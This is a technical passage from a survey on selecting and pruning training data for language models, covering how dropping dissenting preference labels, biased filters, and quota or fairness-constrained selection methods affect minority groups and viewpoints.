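The slope of this loss is $100\,\sigma(r) - 70$, so the loss stops falling when $\sigma(r) = 0.7$. The 30 dissenting labels keep the gap from growing further. If a filter removes some of them, the best gap increases.

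| Dissenting labels kept | Best gap | Predicted chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 10 | 1.95 | 88% |
| 1 | 4.25 | 99% |
| 0 | No upper limit | Approaches 100% |

With no dissenting labels, the loss is $-70\log\sigma(r)$, which keeps falling as the gap $r$ grows, so the labels for this pair set no limit on the gap. In practice, a limited number of training steps and the influence of other examples stop it from growing forever.

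Keeping every label does not guarantee that the trained model will reflect the split. If reinforcement learning puts a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty for departing from the reference model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model produces A $(70/30)^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. At $\beta = 1$, it preserves the 70/30 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A about 4,800 times as often. In the ideal case, DPO gives the same result. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a smaller $\beta$ of 0.05 in most of their DPO runs. So a reward model can represent the minority accurately while the language model almost never gives the answer the minority prefers.

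Real reward models also do poorly at identifying contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and another on every individual label. Including the dissenting labels shrank the reward gaps, as the arithmetic predicts, but it did so for uncontested pairs too. For pairs with high agreement, the average predicted chance of preferring the better response fell from 79% to 67%. Neither model could identify contested pairs by their smaller gaps, and the two scored 0.46 and 0.44 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

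A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each response's reward scored 0.62, a modest improvement, and was just as accurate at predicting preferences. Training such a model requires the individual labels, so a developer who keeps only the majority label can't do it later.

Language-model judges, which supply many of the quality scores used in data selection, have a similar weakness. In the same study, a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A selector that uses such a judge may therefore favor one side on questions where people disagree.

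### Filters and dialect

The clearest evidence about how filters affect different social groups comes from pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. They ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that a classifier had labeled as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages.

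Some of that difference may come from mislabeled pages. In a check on another web corpus, annotators who speak African American Language found its features in only 23% of the texts with the highest classifier confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter can reasonably remove. Developers still have reason to test their filters on dialect, preferably with texts that speakers have checked.

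Mentions of a group can also trigger filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. Among these, a blocklist of sexual terms had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs had flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text, but the sample was chosen to include many cases where automated systems disagreed.

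*Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) reports that when LESS selected fine-tuning data for a hate-speech detection task, it chose very few hateful examples until the budget reached 90% of the pool. The paper attributes this to the method's reliance on validation data, which leads it to take too many examples with the majority label unless it is constrained. These are class labels rather than preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about minority views.

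A brief search found no study that replaced one-shot pruning of preference data with greedy pruning and then measured minority preferences in the trained model.

### Training on what a global model gets wrong

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. The method uses an existing "global" reward model, trained on majority preferences, to score every PRISM pair from a country. In its basic form, it is a one-shot filter that keeps only the pairs where the global model gives the higher score to the response the annotator rejected.

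The method then gives less weight to stronger disagreements. For a chosen response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$, the weight is

$$W = \min\!\left(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(y_+) - r_{\text{glo}}(y_-))/\beta},\; 1\right),$$

where $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global model's score. With $\beta = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the rejected response 0.5 higher, and 0.05 if it scores that response 3 higher. The reason for the weighting is that strong disagreement may come from mistakes or harmful preferences.

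The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries when training starts from a small reward model by OpenAssistant. The last column covers only test pairs where the country's annotator disagreed with the global model.

| Training data for each country | All test pairs | Pairs the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 |
| All pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Filter only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
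| Weights only | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Filter and weights | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Training on the filtered pairs alone taught the models the distinctive preferences but left their overall accuracy below chance. These averages imply that, on pairs where the country and the global model agreed, accuracy was roughly 87% after training on all pairs and 35% after training on the filtered ones. With no examples of agreement, the model seems to have learned to reverse the global model's judgments. A preference dataset therefore needs some examples of majority preferences even when its purpose is to teach a minority's preferences.

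Adding the weights repaired most of the damage. Without tuning, the combination scored 13 points higher than ordinary training on the distinctive pairs and slightly improved overall accuracy. Tuning it for overall accuracy then removed nearly all of the gain on distinctive pairs. Choosing settings by average accuracy can therefore defeat the method's purpose, although Oh, Deepak and colleagues see very high accuracy on those pairs as a possible sign of bias.

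The choice of pairs affected accuracy. In a separate comparison with the same weighting and amount of data, informed filtering averaged 63.7% accuracy and random filtering 60.3%. But with the larger Tülu 3 reward model, filtering and weighting gave 61.4%, below the 62.9% from training on all pairs.

The study also uses "minority" in a narrow sense. It treats each country as one group and uses English conversations, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel. A Chilean reward model could fail to reflect the preferences of a minority within Chile, just as a global model could fail to reflect those of Chileans.

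### Labels that may not deserve protection

Some disagreement doesn't reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person rated the same or similar content more than once. One PRISM annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. An annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

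A selector that keeps every unusual label would keep these too. If the 0 for the reactor request entered the data as a minority view, the model would learn that some people consider such help harmless, even though the annotator may have misread the technical wording.

However, removing inconsistent annotators can skew the data. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of those people may hold a permissive view and express it unevenly. The scale could also explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves the reward model.

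Asking people to rate a few items twice would help separate settled views from random answers, but a developer should not train every settled view into a model. MultiPref includes a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that none are acceptable, the other lists some, and annotators disagreed about which was better. An annotator who chose the list may have meant it and would choose it again. Deciding whether the model should learn to give that answer requires a judgment about animal welfare, which similarity scores and reward gaps can't provide. Zhang, Milli and colleagues likewise say that a developer should be able to learn diverse preferences without having to steer a model toward all of them.

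## Quotas and other protections for small groups

A developer who has decided which examples to protect can reserve part of the selection budget for them. This quota works with both one-shot and greedy methods because it changes which candidates compete with each other without changing how they are scored.

### Source and length quotas

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, mixed 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with 5,000 general requests from Dolly. They scored every example by its gradient influence on a mathematics target, much as LESS does, and kept 1,000. They repeated this with three versions of the pool, and each time top-k selection took only mathematics problems. The table shows how many GSM8K test questions Qwen3 4B answered correctly after training on each selection.

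| Selection | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Top-k | 26.3% |
| Random, with the same prompt lengths as top-k | 32.3% |
| Random | 38.9% |
| Quotas, with mostly reused gradients (CDIS) | 51.0% |
| Quotas, with fresh gradients | 55.3% |

Training only on mathematics gave a mathematics score about 13 points lower than training on a random draw. Top-k also picked prompts from a narrow range of lengths, mostly 30 to 66 words. Training on random examples of similar length led to about half the loss. That sample was also roughly 80% mathematics, so the effects of length and source are hard to separate.

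The quota rule selects 500 examples from each source. It splits each source into four equal groups by prompt length and takes the 125 highest-scoring examples from each group. In a smaller test on 200 questions, the two kinds of quota worked best together, scoring 65.5%, compared with 41.0% for source quotas alone, 10.0% for length quotas alone and 22.0% for top-k. Raising the mathematics share to 70% lowered the score to 40.0%.

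These numbers are noisy. Random selection scored from 28.2% to 52.9% depending on the pool, and retraining on an identical subset changed the score by up to 8.9 points. Still, quotas beat random selection in all three pools. The scores are also lower than the base model usually gets when it sees a few worked examples, and the grading required an exact match, so part of the gain may come from answering in the expected format. When Su, Zhang and Zhang trained Mistral 7B on the subsets chosen for Qwen, the quota subsets scored just under 40% and a random subset scored 42.7%. They tested only mathematics, so it is unknown whether the 500 Dolly examples made the model better at general requests.

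The full method, CDIS, also saves computation by reusing gradients from an earlier copy of the model. It ranks the pool with the old gradients, recomputes the top 30%, and fits a linear correction for the rest. Each repeat selection takes less than a third of the time. The shortcut recovered the unrestricted top-k set exactly, but with quotas it missed 6–14% of the examples that full recomputation would have chosen, all of them from Dolly. Mathematics problems filled the top of the ranking, so the Dolly examples kept scores based on old gradients. Recomputing the top 30% within each source and length group removed almost all of these errors.

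### Error-based quotas for image classes

The best evidence that pruning can remove whole groups comes from image classifiers. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared five pruning methods with random selection and recorded the accuracy on each class. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which the model's confidence in the right label fluctuates most during training. It had some of the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but at a 10% budget it removed entire classes. It tended to cut most from the classes on which the model already did poorly. Vysogorets and colleagues concluded that none of the five methods, which included greedy k-center selection, protected the weakest classes well.

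Their own method, DRoP, gives more places to classes with more errors. A preliminary model measures the accuracy $r_k$ on each class $k$. If the pool has $N$ images, $N_k$ of them in class $k$, and the budget is a share $d$ of the pool, the share of class $k$ to keep is

$$d_k = d\,\frac{1-r_k}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k (1-r_k)\,\frac{N_k}{N}.$$

Suppose class A has 800 images and 90% accuracy, class B has 200 images and 60% accuracy, and the budget is 30%. Then $Z = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The rule keeps 0.3 × 0.1/0.16 = 19% of A and 0.3 × 0.4/0.16 = 75% of B, which is 150 images from each. Proportional shares would keep 240 and 60. At a budget of 50%, the formula gives 125% for B, so the program keeps all 200 images and fills the other 300 places from A.

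The program then fills each quota at random. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 at a 50% budget. The Forgetting method keeps images that a model repeatedly learns and then misclassifies.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 70.0 | 35.8 |
| Random | 64.8 | 30.1 |
| Forgetting | 65.2 | 34.0 |
| Forgetting within DRoP quotas | 64.8 | 34.0 |
| Random within DRoP quotas | 63.7 | 45.3 |

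Random selection within quotas lowered average accuracy by about a point compared with plain random selection, but raised worst-class accuracy by 15 points. Each class has only about 50 test images here, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, the same change raised worst-class accuracy from 10.0% to 20.0% at a 50% budget but made no real difference at 80%.

Vysogorets and colleagues use two classes of points on a line to explain the advantage of random picks. One class is centered at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. When the classes are the same size, the dividing point with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. If the training data instead has twice as many points from the wide class, the best dividing point moves and both error rates become 9.1%.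 A method that discards the easiest points, those near each center, also removes more of the narrow class. But it keeps the points near the boundary, so the dividing point doesn't move.

### Why an earlier study found little harm

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, reached a much milder conclusion. They used three different scores to choose which 80% of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, to keep. Accuracy on individual classes stayed close to that of a model trained on all the data, but dropped slightly for the hardest classes.

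The amount of pruning explains part of the contrast. Removing a fifth of a dataset is far less likely to lose a class than removing half or nine-tenths. Sorscher and colleagues also found that pruning by every score they tested made class sizes more unequal, and that the effect grew with heavier pruning.

They also guarded against this by guaranteeing every class in their standard ImageNet setup at least half the images it would have had under equal pruning. At an 80% budget, that is at least 40% of each class. Their results were worse without this minimum. Their finding is therefore evidence about light pruning with a quota, and it doesn't conflict with what Vysogorets and colleagues found for heavier pruning without one.

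### What carries over to language models

The general risk carries over to language models, since top-k selection removed half of the CDIS pool's examples as a block, but the harm may be smaller. A language model may have learned a good deal about a missing group in pretraining, while a classifier trained from scratch can't recognize a class it has never seen. Sorscher and colleagues found that a pretrained image model fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 could match one fine-tuned on all of it, at least in average accuracy.

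The advantage of random picks within quotas is also uncertain for language models. In the CDIS pool, a plain random draw already takes about half its examples from each source, so it is close to a random draw within the source quotas. Choosing the top-scoring examples within quotas clearly beat the plain random draw with Qwen but lost to it with Mistral.

DRoP's formula is harder to transfer. It needs a group label for every example and an error rate for every group. With open-ended requests, a judge's score would have to stand in for accuracy, and a low score might reflect the judge's tastes. In preference data, disagreement within a group counts as error. If 30% of a group's members disagree with the majority on every pair, a model that gives each response a single score gets at least 30% of the labels wrong however much data it has, so the formula keeps giving places to that group. A group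 with many wrong labels would get extra places for the same reason. The formula can also give a group too few places. A tiny group with five validation examples, all answered correctly, has an error rate of zero and gets none.

### Greedy selection with group limits

If each group has only an upper limit, the greedy program can enforce the limits by skipping candidates from full groups. The permitted selections then form a partition matroid. In any matroid, every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and a smaller permitted set can always be extended with some example from a larger one. An early pick therefore can't prevent the program from selecting as many examples as the limits allow.

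Upper limits don't secure a minimum share, because the budget can run out before a small group gets its places. El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization*, solve this by holding places in reserve. Let $n_c$ be the number of examples chosen so far from group $c$, with a minimum $\ell_c$ and a maximum $u_c$. With a budget of $k$, the program considers a candidate only if, after adding it,

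$$n_c \le u_c \text{ for every group} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c \max(n_c, \ell_c) \le k.$$

It then takes the permitted candidate with the largest marginal gain.

In the invented pool of 100 examples, facility location left out the minority viewpoint B at a budget of three. Suppose the developer requires at least one example from B. The first two picks still come from mainstream subtopics. A third mainstream pick plus the required example from B would bring the total to four, which exceeds the budget, so the program takes its third example from B. The requirement lowers the value of the set by 4%.

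For a monotone submodular function, this rule always reaches at least half the value of the best selection that meets the limits, and sometimes only half. Suppose the limits require one example from each of two groups. The first group has an example on topic 1 and another on topic 2, and the second group has only an example on topic 1. If greedy selection starts with the first group's example on topic 1, its second pick adds nothing, and the selection covers one topic when it could have covered two. More complex algorithms restore the 63% guarantee that greedy selection has without group limits.

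Losses were much smaller in practice. When El Halabi and colleagues tested group limits on a social network, film ratings, census records and bank calls, the limits lowered the objective by less than 15%. Selections made without the limits often violated them by a wide margin. With upper limits alone, a selection of 600 census records still had about 100 violations. The researchers measured the value of the chosen sets but did not train models on them.

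Adding a second set of limits makes the problem much harder. For example, a developer might want at most one preference pair per prompt and also a minimum number of pairs from each group of annotators. Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, note that an earlier algorithm for such cases guarantees only half of each minimum, rounded down, so a group with a minimum of one pair may get none. Their randomized algorithm guarantees each group $1-\varepsilon$ of its minimum on average, and about $0.5\,\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 90% of the minimum but only 5% of the value. The trade-off was far milder in their experiments than in these worst-case guarantees.

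### Maximizing the worst-covered group

A quota counts a group's examples without checking how well they represent the group. Ten near-copies of one complaint would fill a quota of ten. An alternative is to measure how well the selection covers each group and to maximize the lowest result:

$$g(S) = \min_i \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{u \in U_i} f_u(S),$$

where $U_i$ is group $i$, $m_i$ is its size, and $f_u(S)$ measures how well the selection $S$ serves member $u$. With facility location, $f_u(S)$ is the similarity between $u$ and its nearest chosen example. In the invented pool with a budget of three, swapping one mainstream pick for an example from B raises the lower of the two groups' averages from 0.20 to 0.80.

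*Balancing Utility and Fairness in Submodular Maximization* (Wang, Bonchi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nine people in one group and three in another. The task is to choose two of four items.

| Item | Covered in the group of nine | Covered in the group of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (both also covered by item 2) | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

Items 1 and 2 cover the most people, nine, but all of them are in the larger group. Items 1 and 4 do best for the worst-covered group. They cover seven people, 56% of the larger group and 67% of the smaller one. Wang, Bonchi and colleagues propose a compromise that maximizes total coverage while keeping the worst-covered group's coverage above a set fraction of the highest coverage possible for the worst-covered group. If that fraction is one-half, the compromise selects items 1 and 3, which cover eight people, including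 a third of the smaller group.

The ordinary greedy loop doesn't work for this objective. At the start, every group has zero coverage, so a pick that helps only one group leaves the minimum at zero and has the same gain as a useless pick. The minimum of several submodular functions is also generally not submodular. In a constructed example in *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016), plain greedy selection reached 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an algorithm called Saturate Greedy reached 0.985. Saturate-style algorithms set a target level for all groups and ignore any coverage above it, which makes the problem submodular again. Their guarantee holds only if they can exceed the budget, because no efficient algorithm that stays within the budget can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best minimum unless P = NP.

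Putting the worst-covered group first can also greatly reduce total coverage. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019) constructs networks in which doing so lowers total reach by an arbitrarily large factor. A similar problem could arise in a data pool if one of the groups were a cluster of broken text that nothing else resembles.

### Who defines the groups

Every method in this section except CDIS's fallback for unlabeled data starts from known groups. Source and prompt length are easy to record, but grouping by them protects viewpoints only by accident. CDIS fills each quota with the examples that score highest for mathematics, so its 500 Dolly examples are probably the general requests most useful for mathematics. It could therefore drop a dissenting view found in Dolly even while filling Dolly's quota.

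If the pool has no group labels, a developer can cluster it. Su, Zhang and Zhang clustered their gradients into eight groups, which separated mathematics problems from Dolly's general requests with 99.8% purity. But two opinions on the same question are much more alike than a mathematics problem and a general request, so this result is weak evidence that clustering can separate viewpoints. QDIT used no groups and still improved performance on the prompts the model handled worst, but those prompts may not come from the people a developer wants to protect.

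People also belong to several groups at once. A preference label might come from a woman over 55 who writes in Hindi, and count toward three minimums. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, proved that when an example can belong to three or more groups, even checking whether any selection meets all the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. If the limits need to hold only on average, a fast method can again find a selection with about 63% of the best value. A developer could avoid overlap by treating every combination as its own group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two genders, five age bands, five countries and three levels of education make 150 groups, which leaves six or seven places for each in a selection of 1,000 examples.

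### Equal or proportional shares

Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples has groups of 9,000, 900 and 100, and a model gets 90%, 80% and 60% of them right, respectively. There are at least three ways to divide a selection budget of 500 examples among the groups.

| Rule | Large group | Medium group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 450 | 45 | 5 |
| DRoP quotas | 402 | 80 | 18 |
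| Equal shares, as far as the data allows | 200 | 200 | 100 |

Proportional shares give the small group only five examples. Equal shares raise it from 1% of the pool to 20% of the training data, which also gives more weight to any errors in its examples.

Proportional minimums can also round down to zero, as proportional cluster shares can. *Group Fairness in Non-monotone Submodular Maximization* (2023) requires the number chosen from each group $V_i$ to satisfy

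$$\lfloor \alpha |V_i| \rfloor \le |S \cap V_i| \le \lfloor \beta |V_i| \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In their social network test, El Halabi and colleagues let each group's share fall up to five percentage points below its share of the population, so any group under 5% had no minimum at all. In their bank data, by contrast, they required at least 10% from every age group, including the over-70s, who made up 1.2% of the records.

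It isn't clear from the experiments whether equal or proportional shares train better models. The main CDIS result came from two sources of the same size, for which the two rules give the same shares. With clusters in place of source labels, proportional shares scored 57.9% and equal shares 35.0%, in single runs on one pool. In Ivison and colleagues' unbalanced pool, however, equal shares per source did better than plain random sampling.

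For preference data, equal shares for different topics preserve the balance of opinion within each topic, but equal shares for the two sides of one question make opinion look evenly divided. If 70 people prefer response A and 30 prefer B, keeping 30 labels from each side makes a Bradley–Terry reward model fit a reward gap of zero between A and B.
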